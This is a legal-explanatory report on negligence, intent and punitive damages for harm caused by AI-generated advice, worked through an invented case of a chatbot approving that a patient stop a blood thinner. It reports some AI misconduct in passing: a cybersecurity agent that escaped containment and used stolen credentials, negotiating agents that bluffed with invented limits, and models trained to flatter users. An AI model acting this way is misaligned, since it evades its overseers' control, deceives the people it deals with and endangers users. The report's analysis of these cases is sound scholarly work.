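# Negligence, intent and other ways of classifying harm from AI-generated advice

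## What AI advice is and how the law grades fault

Generative AI models are programs that produce new text, images or sound in response to a request. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to ask whether a mole looks dangerous, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or what to do with an inheritance. Sometimes the answer is wrong, the person acts on it, and harm results. A lawyer or prosecutor then has to work out what kind of wrong, if any, somebody committed.

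The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on harm from AI-generated advice. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) describes injured people turning instead to tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which one person can claim money from another for causing harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general rules of tort, contract and crime can already handle AI, and that statutes written early for one technology tend to be brittle and to protect the biggest firms. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose model rules many courts follow, approved a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which looks for principles in existing tort doctrine. For now, the legal categories are mostly old ones, and many depend on what somebody wanted, knew or overlooked.

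### Advice, information, fiction and action

In this report, AI-generated advice means output from a generative model that a person could act on, whether or not the model's maker calls it advice. A company may describe its chatbot as informational or as entertainment, and those labels can matter in court, but they do not change what readers do with the answers.

General information describes a class of things, such as an explanation that blood thinners slow clotting and that stopping them raises the risk of a clot. "Yes, you can stop yours on Tuesday" is advice, because it applies to one person's situation. The distinction is harder to draw with chatbots than with books, because a user may mention his own prescription, ask a general question three messages later, and reasonably read the reply as being about him.

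Fiction and role play are harder to separate from advice. Someone who asks for a scene in which a doctor tells a patient to throw away his pills has asked for a story, but a reader can still act on the doctor's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy's suicide, the chatbot had played a lover and urged him to "come home" to it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) attributes this exchange, among others, to design choices: intimate engagement, a persona that the system kept up, and missing safeguards. Fictional output like this falls within the definition of advice if a person could act on it.

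Someone has to read AI advice and decide to follow it, whereas an AI agent carries out steps itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Hilbert recounts a test in which operators had switched off a cybersecurity agent's safety classifiers. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems, taking some 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. When the harm comes from advice, the defendant can argue that the user's own choice caused it. Och expects courts to disagree about this argument, with some treating overreliance on AI as a break in the chain of causation and others as something the company should have foreseen.

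### The blood-thinner case

An invented case makes the categories easier to compare. A man who takes a blood thinner every day asks a general chatbot whether he may stop the drug before upcoming dental work. The chatbot answers yes without asking why he takes it. He stops taking it and has a stroke.

The missing question makes the answer dangerous. Some people take blood thinners because an irregular heartbeat can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. For them, a few days without the drug may be far riskier than a bleeding gum, which a dentist can usually control.

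In the basic version, one company both trained the model and runs the chatbot. No employee saw the exchange, and nobody wished the man harm. It is not known whether the company had noticed this kind of failure in testing. Any of these facts can change while the others stay the same. The test records might show repeated warnings, a dental clinic might run the chatbot, or a dentist might have typed the question and repeated the reply. The legal category may differ between these versions, even though the man has the same stroke in each.

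### Who can be a defendant

Four kinds of party could face a claim. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or professional that offers it to others in a service, such as a clinic with a chatbot on its website. The user asks the question and receives the answer. He is often the victim, in which case his conduct matters mainly because it may reduce what he recovers, but he can also be a defendant if he harms someone else by following the advice. A professional who passes the answer on to a patient or client has his own obligations, regardless of its source.

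Hilbert sorts these parties by the decisions they control. Developers choose what the system optimises for and what data and feedback shape it, so they are responsible for its general tendencies and known ways of failing. Deployers choose the audience, the safeguards and the warnings. Users choose the prompt and what to do with the result. Hilbert adds a continuing duty to watch for harm once a system is in use. In the stroke case, the question for the developer is why the model tends to answer drug questions without asking why the drug was prescribed, for the deployer why a service for the general public let such answers through, and for the man whether he ignored a warning.

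A plaintiff does not have to know who controlled the risk before he sues. As Och explains, he can name many companies at the outset and use the evidence-gathering stage to find out. A company far back in the supply chain can remain a defendant for a long time. In *Garcia*, Google did not run the chatbot, but it remained a defendant because the plaintiff alleged that it had contributed underlying technology while knowing the risks.

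The model cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, which is something that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, defines "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. A model is none of these. It owns nothing it could pay damages with, and a court cannot usefully fine or imprison it. Its exclusion is a legal choice, since the law already gives legal personality to corporations, which are not human.

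Hilbert argues that no such change is needed, since every machine learning system starts from an objective that some human chose, and human decisions follow at each later stage. This is convincing as an answer to the worry that there will be nobody to sue. It goes less far towards showing fault. Choosing to train a model to predict the next word is a long way from choosing to tell a man to drop his medication, and Hilbert accepts that responsibility weakens as the link between a decision and a particular output loosens. (Whether a model could have intentions of its own is a separate puzzle, and the answer would not make it a party to a lawsuit.)

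### The ladder of fault

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the criminal lawyer's term for the state of mind that a rule requires. The *Model Penal Code* recognises four such states. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case about sentencing, uses examples of drivers to illustrate the three most culpable.

Purpose is the highest level of fault. A person acts purposely when causing the result is his "conscious object". In Kagan's example, a driver steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him.

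Knowledge requires awareness that the result is practically certain, whether or not the person wants it. For example, a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going knows he is practically certain to hit the pedestrian, even though he would prefer an empty road.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. An example is a driver who texts in traffic even though he knows he could hit someone.

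Negligence covers people who should have been aware of such a risk but were not. An example is a driver who backs out of a driveway without looking, never considering that someone might be there, and hits a cyclist. Unlike the texting driver, he was unaware of the risk. Internal emails and test results matter so much in suits against companies because they can show whether the company knew of the risk.

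Strict liability, the lowest grade, requires no bad state of mind. If a carmaker inspects its cars carefully but one leaves the factory with a faulty brake line that causes a crash, the carmaker must still pay for the crash.

Two of these words mean different things in criminal and civil law. Negligence in the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from reasonable care, while in a civil suit an ordinary lapse is enough. The Code equates "intentionally" with "purposely", but intent in tort also covers knowledge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave this wider, traditional definition in her separate opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), under which a person intends a consequence if he desires it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. A claim that a company "intentionally" hurt its users could therefore mean that it wanted the harm or only that it knew the harm was coming.

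Knowledge is a difficult level of fault to apply to AI companies because they have so many users. Hilbert multiplies OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania by 900 million users to get 630,000 people a week. A company of that size can be nearly sure that some answer will hurt somebody. Tort law does not ordinarily treat such statistical certainty as intent. If it did, every carmaker would be considered to intend its customers' crashes. But the same figures can help prove recklessness, which means that a company knew of a risk and took it anyway.

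Under the Code, proof of a higher state of mind also satisfies a lower one, so a plaintiff who proves more than he needs does not hurt his case on liability. The state of mind he proves still has large practical effects, as this simplified table for the United States shows.

| Rung | What someone must prove | Punitive damages? | Does insurance usually pay? | Does criminal law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
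| Purpose | The defendant wanted the harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | The defendant knew the harm was practically certain | Usually | Usually not | Yes |
| Recklessness | The defendant knew of a serious risk and took it without justification | In many states | Often, for the compensation | Yes, for many offences |
| Negligence | A reasonable person would have taken more care | No, though some states allow them for gross negligence | Yes | Sometimes, for gross lapses |
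| Strict liability | A defect, or another trigger set by law, caused the harm | Not on this basis alone | Yes | Mainly for regulatory offences |

U.S. states differ on how serious a defendant's fault must be to justify punitive damages. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Exxon Valdez oil spill case, describes standards ranging from malice down to recklessness and, in some states, gross negligence. Maryland requires actual malice. The amounts are hard to predict. In one large study of state jury trials, the median punitive award was 0.62 times the compensation, but the mean was 2.90 times because a few awards were enormous. English courts allow punitive damages only in narrow situations, Canadian courts rarely award them, and France and Germany do not have them.

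Insurance, however, can give a plaintiff a reason not to prove intent. California's Insurance Code, section 533, bars an insurer from paying for a loss that the policyholder caused by a "wilful act", but keeps it liable for negligence. The law firm Blank Rome, in its *California Corner* column, adds that reckless or grossly negligent conduct generally does not trigger the bar, and that the insurer may still pay for the policyholder's lawyers. A plaintiff who proves intent to injure may therefore win a larger judgment but lose access to the insurer's money. This hardly matters when the defendant is a giant developer with its own cash, but it could decide whether the man with the stroke collects anything from a small clinic.

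The table also assumes that ordinary insurance policies cover AI harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several kinds of existing policy already do so "silently", without mentioning AI, and they expect dedicated AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. The think tank CSIS, however, warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are pulling back from covering AI. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance, so a broad rule of strict liability would make customers pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices.

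In criminal law, the *Model Penal Code* sets recklessness as the minimum where a statute names no mental state. The exceptions at the bottom of the fault scale are mostly what the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* calls "public welfare" or "regulatory" offences, some of which require no guilty state of mind.

The basic facts of the blood-thinner case cannot support a finding of purpose or knowledge. Recklessness would require evidence that someone at the company was aware of the danger. Negligence and strict liability remain possible, but each has further requirements.

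### How a civil case proceeds

One event can lead to both a prosecution and a lawsuit. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a casebook chapter, gives the example of a driver who is guilty of a crime and also liable for negligence, in separate proceedings with different purposes. The state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the injured person sues and has to show only that his claims are more likely true than not.

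If the man sues in federal court, his lawyer files a complaint that sets out what happened, why he holds the company responsible and what he wants. The complaint might allege that the company's own testers had seen the chatbot approve stopping medication without asking why the patient took it. Even an allegation this specific is still unproven at this stage.

The company generally has 21 days to answer, and before answering it can file a motion to dismiss. According to the U.S. Courts guide to civil cases for journalists, the company may argue in such a motion that the court lacks authority over the case, or that the complaint does not state a claim the law recognises. When ruling on the second argument, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true. If the judge denies the motion, the ruling means roughly that the law might give the man a remedy if the testers really saw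 what he alleges, but no one has yet decided whether they did.

Next comes discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. The test records, if they exist, would come out at this stage. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that no factual dispute requires a trial and that the law is clearly on its side. Any remaining claims go to trial, where a jury of six to twelve people must normally be unanimous.

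The overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement, according to U.S. Courts. Its guide *Civil Cases* says that judges encourage the parties to settle to avoid the cost and delay of a trial. The terms of a settlement often stay private, and a settlement does not establish whether the company was at fault.

The stage of a case therefore matters as much as its result. In *Garcia*, the judge wrote in a 2025 ruling on a motion to dismiss that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". Even specialists confuse early rulings with findings of liability. Hilbert writes that a company using AI to screen job applicants "was held liable" in *Mobley v. Workday*, but the 2024 ruling only allowed claims against Workday to go forward. *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a suit over the design of social media apps, did reach a jury, which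 awarded punitive damages and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". A judge can still set such a verdict aside, and an appeal court can reverse it.

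## Whose intent could count when a chatbot gives the advice

In the blood-thinner case nobody at the company wished the man harm, and nobody saw the exchange. The same is probably true of most harm from chatbots, and it worries some lawyers. Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the fear that rules about intent could end up protecting anyone who lets a machine do the work. The fear rests on a short argument:

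1. Some rules make a defendant liable only if somebody acted with intent, or at least with knowledge or recklessness.
2. A model has no such states of mind.
3. No human intended this particular answer.
4. So nobody is liable under those rules, however bad the answer was.

This immunity argument applies to most serious crimes and, in much of the United States, to punitive damages. It also applies to some defamation claims, because a public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. It does not apply to negligence or strict liability, so the man could still sue over his stroke.

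The gap matters most when a human adviser would have been seriously at fault. Someone who knew that stopping the drug was dangerous, but said yes anyway to keep a customer happy, would risk punitive damages and perhaps prosecution. If a chatbot gives the same answer for what looks like the same reason, the company behind it might face only a negligence claim.

### Whether a model has intent

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the premise that a model has no intent of its own. In philosophy, a thought has intentionality when it is about something. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to her, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The woman would be mistaken if there were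 no dog, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has only malfunctioned.

Keshet argues that an agent is morally responsible only if it can commit itself to an act and regard the act as its own. A deliberate liar meets this condition, while a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure does not. Keshet thinks this kind of commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, and that language models have only derived intentionality.

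His title refers to how these models produce text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the software then selects one. Suppose the reply to the man has a 60% chance of beginning with "Yes" and a 30% chance of beginning with "Why". He could get the dangerous answer one day and the right question the next. Keshet argues that this random selection makes the replies vary but does not give them an author. He says the same of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several drafts, because they select among drafts by likelihood, consistency or an outside score.

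Keshet's case depends on the claim that nothing a model computes means anything to the model. The randomness matters less than the title suggests, because he would still deny that a model had chosen anything even if a developer set it always to pick the most probable token. Functionalists, who define mental states by the causal role they play, reject the distinction he relies on between computation and meaning. He replies that the right input and output do not show that a system's states mean anything to it, but his paper describes no experiment that would settle the matter.

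Lawyers, however, can use a less demanding definition of intent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes AI agents as having goals because their behaviour tends to bring about particular results, without claiming that they feel anything when they fail. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise describes the behaviour of any system that pursues an objective or optimises a reward as functionally intentional.

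Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts have never treated intent as simply a matter of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew.

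The corporate example is of limited help because corporate criminal liability still presupposes a culpable human whose intent can pass to the company, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency*. There may be no human with that intent behind a chatbot's answer. A court could agree with Keshet about machine minds and still treat a chatbot's output as intentional for some legal purpose, provided it had a good reason and a person or company to hold responsible. Keshet himself writes about moral responsibility, which he leaves with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

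### Whether a human intended the answer

Hilbert disputes the premise that no human intended the answer. He groups the decisions of developers, deployers and users into five layers: the choice of objective, training, deployment, the user's prompt, and oversight after release.

He compares a model to a die. A manufacturer whose die can land only one way knows what every roll will show. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but no particular roll. Suppose that somebody gets hurt whenever the same number comes up five times running. The manufacturer does not intend any given streak, but can work out how often streaks will happen. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for five sixes. For five of any number it is about 0.08%, or one in 1,296.)

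On this account, a language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its makers shaped the odds through training data, architecture and fine-tuning. They act purposefully when they choose the odds, but their fault for a particular bad answer depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the rare outcomes.

Hilbert also borrows a principle from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that a person who intends an end also intends the means he takes to it. By this principle, a company that trains its model to agree with people in order to get high ratings intends the agreement. But the principle doesn't cover the man's stroke, which is a side effect because it does nothing to raise the ratings. Under tort law, the harm would be intentional only if the company knew that it was substantially certain to follow.

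Hilbert does not think unexpected behaviour breaks the chain. When a model finds a strange way to score well on the goal its makers set, he thinks they are more responsible for setting that goal, not less. The chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one that did not derive from earlier human input, which he says no existing system can do.

Hilbert cites safety scores for emotional grooming and manipulation from KORA, a child-safety benchmark, as evidence that companies choose these tendencies. In order of release, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and GPT-5.4 scored 77%. The scores show that much safer behaviour was technically possible by December 2025, but not that anybody knowingly accepted less safe behaviour. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media, draws a stronger conclusion than the scores support.

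In most cases nobody intended the answer, but recklessness does not require intent, just as the texting driver can be reckless without intending a crash. Gervais and Nay similarly reason that a company that releases a powerful system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards can disregard a known danger without foreseeing the exact harm. The immunity argument is therefore strong only where a rule requires purpose or knowledge.

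### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin accept that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and look for rules that work without them. Courts already have two ways to handle minds they cannot inspect. They can ascribe an intention, treating a person as if he had a certain state of mind whatever he really thought, or they can apply an objective standard, comparing his conduct with that of a hypothetical reasonable person.

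The essay recommends that courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It also recommends that where a rule would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, the rule should require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and implement the program.

The presumption is broader than the authority cited for it. Ayres and Balkin cite a passage in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of tort law by the American Law Institute, that uses the test of substantial certainty, but a foreseeable consequence can be quite unlikely. If a chatbot "intended" every foreseeable misstatement, ordinary errors would become intentional wrongs. The requirement of reasonable care is easier to defend, and the essay's own examples depend almost entirely on it.

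Ayres and Balkin borrow from the law on principals and agents to decide who owes this care. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, as an employee does for an employer. The employer must pay for wrongs that the employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. By analogy, a clinic that uses a chatbot to answer patients would be responsible for the answers. An employer can also be liable for training or supervising its staff badly, and a developer could likewise be liable for training its model carelessly. A company that hosts a program for others to use would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use if a reasonable person would know that it might cause harm.

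The comparison with employees is loose. Mukherjee and Chang note that a legal agent must be a person who consents to the role and owes duties of loyalty. *AI agent agency* adds that agency law exists largely to restrain people tempted to put their own interests first. An AI system has no reputation to protect, and it follows rules from trainers, providers and users at once, so it cannot give any of them undivided loyalty. Hilbert thinks the employer's rule fits deployers well but doubts how far it extends to the developer. Ayres and Balkin can accept most of this, because they mainly use agency law for the idea that whoever hands over a task should bear the risk of its going wrong.

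The standard Ayres and Balkin propose is sometimes stricter than the one for a human adviser. A person accused of defaming a public figure can escape liability by showing that he was merely careless, but a company whose model invented the same story could not. The company would have to take reasonable care wherever a human adviser must. If the chatbot does the work of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put the client's interests first, the company would owe the client the highest care. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty.

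Ayres and Balkin's main example fits awkwardly with that principle. Someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and the model invents some. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than to a journalist who failed to check his facts. The model's designers should choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, keep the system up to date, and warn users, although a warning would not excuse a careless design.

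Under this approach the court examines the design of the system, so a single bad answer proves little. A dentist who told the man to stop his blood thinner without asking why he took it would have been careless. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the company could reply that it had trained and tested the chatbot reasonably and that this was a rare failure. The man would then have a harder case against the company than against the dentist. Treating the chatbot like an employee would avoid this result, because the company would be responsible for the reply as if a member of staff had given it. That rule is much stricter, and the essay contains support for both approaches.

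Ayres and Balkin also explain why a company should lose the protection that state-of-mind rules give to people. In *Counterman v. Colorado* the Supreme Court required proof of a guilty mind for online threats, partly because people who fear punishment may keep quiet even when they have a right to speak. A program has no liberty to lose and does not fear punishment. Readers have an interest in hearing what it produces, but free-speech doctrine generally applies the same standard whether it is protecting speakers or listeners.

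This reasoning leaves out the people and companies who would be the defendants. A developer that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse all questions about drugs, including those it would have answered well. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a partial answer: he prefers negligence to other ways of governing general-purpose models partly because it takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. A court could therefore count the chatbot's good answers when it decides how much caution was reasonable. This is reassuring when only money is at stake, but it is a weaker reason for imprisoning an executive for carelessness.

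### Reading intent from how a system behaves

Gervais and Nay want to keep the category of intentional conduct and find a way to apply it to AI. They separate three questions that writers on the subject often treat as one. Status concerns whether the system is a legal person with rights, and they say it should not be. Attribution concerns whose conduct the output counts as, and whether the law should treat it as intentional. Governance covers the institutions that manage the risk, such as liability rules, regulation and insurance.

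Gervais and Nay reject the objection that treating a machine's conduct as intentional effectively makes it a person. They argue that attribution applies to one legal rule at a time, gives the system no rights, and leaves a human or a company to pay. A chatbot's output might count as intentional in a product liability case without proving anything about anyone's guilt in a criminal case.

They list five factors for deciding when to attribute intent, and a single reply about a blood thinner scores unevenly on them:

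- **Autonomy** is low, because the chatbot only answers a question.
- **Goal persistence** is hard to detect in one exchange.
- **Induced reliance** depends on whether the company designed the chatbot to seem caring or authoritative.
- **Opacity** is high, since even the developer may be unable to explain the answer.
- **Deployment context** counts against the company, because health is a high-risk field.

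Opacity and deployment context are better seen as reasons to make the plaintiff's task easier when proof is hard to get or the stakes are high than as signs of intent. A court could do that openly. Hilbert, for instance, would presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company try to prove otherwise.

Two experiments support the factors of autonomy and persistence. In the first, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a piece of server software and then sabotaged its work with missing files, permission errors and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials the agent often changed its methods but never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached a deal, and they bluffed by inventing budget limits that nobody had given them.

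These results apply more to agents than to advice. As *Acting with AI* (2026) observes, when a model only produces text, the chain from prompt to answer to the user's decision is short and easy to follow. The bluffing is more relevant here because it shows that a model can produce a useful falsehood that no one requested. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so an independent replication would be useful.

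Mukherjee and Chang use a system's behaviour as evidence about the people who made it. They call their method operational agency, and it looks for three things in the technical record:

- The system's **goal-directedness** stands in for intent. Lawyers would look for it in the reward function, which is the formula that scores the model's output during training, and in the examples used for fine-tuning.
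- Its **predictive processing** stands in for foresight. The evidence includes logged warnings, risk scores and the information in the training data.
- Its **safety architecture** shows how much care the makers took.

The method can distinguish degrees of fault. A reward function written to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. An instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence, because the designers wanted users' attention and the harm was a side effect.

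Mukherjee and Chang's argument is weakest where it uses training data as evidence of foresight. A large model was almost certainly trained on medical texts explaining why some patients must not stop blood thinners, but that doesn't show that anyone at the company knew the chatbot would fail to apply them. If developers were expected to foresee everything in the training data, almost any harm would count as foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave courts to decide the limits of this idea.

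Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence, and then take the average:

$$\text{FIT score} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

Under the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT), a system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and one that scores 3.6 or more is at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, or level 3. A chatbot answering one question might score 1 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 2 for coherence and 0 for the rest, for an average of 0.8, or level 0.

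The score could help a company decide how closely to supervise a system, and a developer could lower it by limiting memory, planning or access to tools. But it is a poor guide to fault, because the chatbot at level 0 can still cause a stroke, and the average doesn't measure what the chatbot's makers wanted or knew. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

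### Ignorance and flattery in the blood-thinner case

Two versions of the case show where these theories differ. In the first, the man asks a neutral question. The model's training text contained a lot of advice that patients can briefly pause their medication before minor procedures, but little about the exceptions. The model says yes out of what looks like ignorance.

In the second, he adds that he hates the bruises and hopes he can stop. This model says yes because the company fine-tuned it on users' ratings, and users liked answers that agreed with them. Keshet describes models learning to predict the next token in human text but leaves out this stage of training. Hilbert notes that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also turn human judgments of answers into a reward. Through those judgments, human preferences shaped the words the man read much more directly, though they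 did not give the model a mind.

| Theory | The model errs from ignorance | The model flatters the man |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity argument | Nobody is liable under rules that require intent | The same |
| Ayres and Balkin | The company is liable if its design, testing or safeguards were unreasonable | The same test, but unreasonable design is easier to show |
| Gervais and Nay | Little reason to treat the advice as intentional, apart from the medical setting and the opacity | A stronger case, because the design encouraged agreement and reliance |
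| Mukherjee and Chang | The goal looks innocent, so risk logs and safeguards decide the case | The reward is evidence of recklessness or negligence, but not of a wish to harm |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | A low score | Probably the same low score |
| Keshet | The model chose nothing, so responsibility stays with people | The same |
| Hilbert | Fault depends on what the developer and deployer should have foreseen | More serious fault, if the company could foresee where the reward would lead |

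An expert witness could find out which version had happened by asking the same model the question many times in different words. If 4% of the answers to neutral questions said the patient may stop, compared with 60% when the asker hoped to stop, that would point to flattery. If nearly all the answers said yes, ignorance would be more likely. The expert could also ask directly whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat can safely stop a blood thinner. A correct answer would show that the model had the information and failed to use it.

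To find out where the behavior came from, the expert would need to compare versions of the model from before and after the company trained it on ratings, and check whether the reward system scored "yes" higher than "why do you take it?". Tests on the public chatbot cannot show this. Evidence of what anyone at the company knew would still have to come from emails, test reports and testimony.

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect evidence, because it is about how much carelessness should count when nobody meant any harm. If the company rewarded approval but tested thoroughly for flattery and added sensible safeguards, and the chatbot still gave the man a bad answer, Ayres and Balkin would find little fault with the company, since it took reasonable care. Gervais and Nay could still treat the chatbot's influence on him as intentional, because the company designed the system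 to win his approval. If a company had no such aim and simply never tested its chatbot on questions about medication, Ayres and Balkin, read literally, would hold it liable even under rules that require recklessness from a human. Mukherjee and Chang would want evidence that it had ignored a danger it knew about.

The more immediate problem for the man's lawyer is that the evidence may disappear. Developers update and retire models, so a test on the current version may reveal little about the one that answered him. Gervais and Nay recommend that regulators require companies to keep logs and track versions, and that courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled a system but cannot reconstruct how it behaved.

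## When a company's design choice is more than careless

Suppose the records in the blood-thinner case survive. In March, a tester at the company reports that the chatbot told 30 of 200 simulated patients to stop their blood thinner without asking why they took it. In April, her manager replies that fixing this would delay the launch, and in July the man has his stroke.

Those two messages could matter more in court than the answer he received, because they let his lawyer argue that the company knew of the danger and went ahead, not only that it should have noticed. That argument makes punitive damages possible, but the lawyer would still have to show what the manager understood, that her decision counts as the company's, and that the risk was unjustified.

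### How lawyers prove what a company knew

According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), plaintiffs suing OpenAI over ChatGPT will look for internal test results, employees' messages and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. A test result alone shows that somebody could have known about a danger, so a lawyer also needs an email reporting the result, or a witness from a meeting where it was discussed, to prove that somebody did know.

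A vague warning that a model sometimes gets medicine wrong is weak evidence of recklessness. Every developer already knows this, and if knowing it were enough, every launch would be reckless. The tester's report is stronger evidence because it identifies the drug, the missing question and a failure rate of 15%.

Dates matter too. A test that the company first ran in August cannot show what it knew in July. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code also generally stops plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that companies do not put off repairs for fear of how they will look. (The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester*, in 1974, that this bar does not cover strict liability claims.)

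Even a specific, early warning does not prove that the company was reckless, because recklessness means taking a risk without justification. If the company had responded by making the chatbot ask about heart conditions, and failures had fallen from 30 to 2 in a second test, the same records would be evidence of care.

A company might try to avoid liability for known risks by not testing for them. But in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Under that standard, a company that never thought about drug questions would be careless at most, but one that cancelled its medication tests because the last results were embarrassing would be much more likely to be treated as knowing the risk.

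### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

In an ordinary negligence case, what an employee learns at work usually counts as the company's knowledge if it concerns her job. The tester's report would therefore show that the company had notice in March, even if nobody senior read it.

Some courts also add up what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly used several cheques at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeals court approved the instruction. If one employee of a chatbot company knows that the model skips follow-up questions, and another knows that thousands of people ask it about blood thinners, a court could use the same reasoning to find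 that the company knew of the danger, even if no one there had ever thought about it.

Courts are more reluctant to build an intention this way. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, another federal appeals court looked for an individual official with the guilty state of mind. This seems right. A company's knowledge can be pieced together from what different employees know, but two employees who each made an innocent decision have not jointly decided to hurt anyone.

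A second company can also be liable because of what it knew, as the plaintiff in *Garcia* alleged of Google. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group on the plaintiff's side, reports that the judge found the allegation of "actual knowledge" sufficient at an early stage of the case. It says the judge also kept Character.AI's two founders in the case because of their personal involvement.

### California's test for punitive damages

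Many of the ChatGPT lawsuits are in California, where section 3294 of the Civil Code governs punitive damages. A plaintiff must prove four things:

1. The defendant breached an obligation that does not arise from a contract. Negligence and product liability qualify, but breaking a promise in a subscription agreement does not.
2. The defendant was guilty of malice, oppression or fraud.
3. The evidence of this is clear and convincing, which means that it makes the accusation highly probable. The rest of the case needs only to be more likely true than not.
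4. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent committed the misconduct, authorised it or ratified it. The plaintiff can also show that such a person knew in advance that an employee was unfit and employed him in conscious disregard of others' safety.

The jury may still refuse to award anything. If it does make an award, California also bars insurers from paying it.

Malice can mean either intent to injure the plaintiff or "despicable" conduct carried out with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. Oppression is despicable conduct that puts someone through cruel and unjust hardship, in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud is deliberately lying about or concealing an important fact, with the intent to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise injure them.

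Conscious disregard is close to recklessness but harder to prove. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. The conduct must also be "despicable", meaning bad enough for reasonable people to despise it. A jury could find that the manager in the blood-thinner case took an unjustified risk and still not consider a hurried decision about a launch date despicable.

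The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, but senior managers had gone ahead without the fixes, which were cheap. Ford argued that malice required a wish to injure somebody, but the court held that conscious disregard of the probability of injury to the public was enough. The jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

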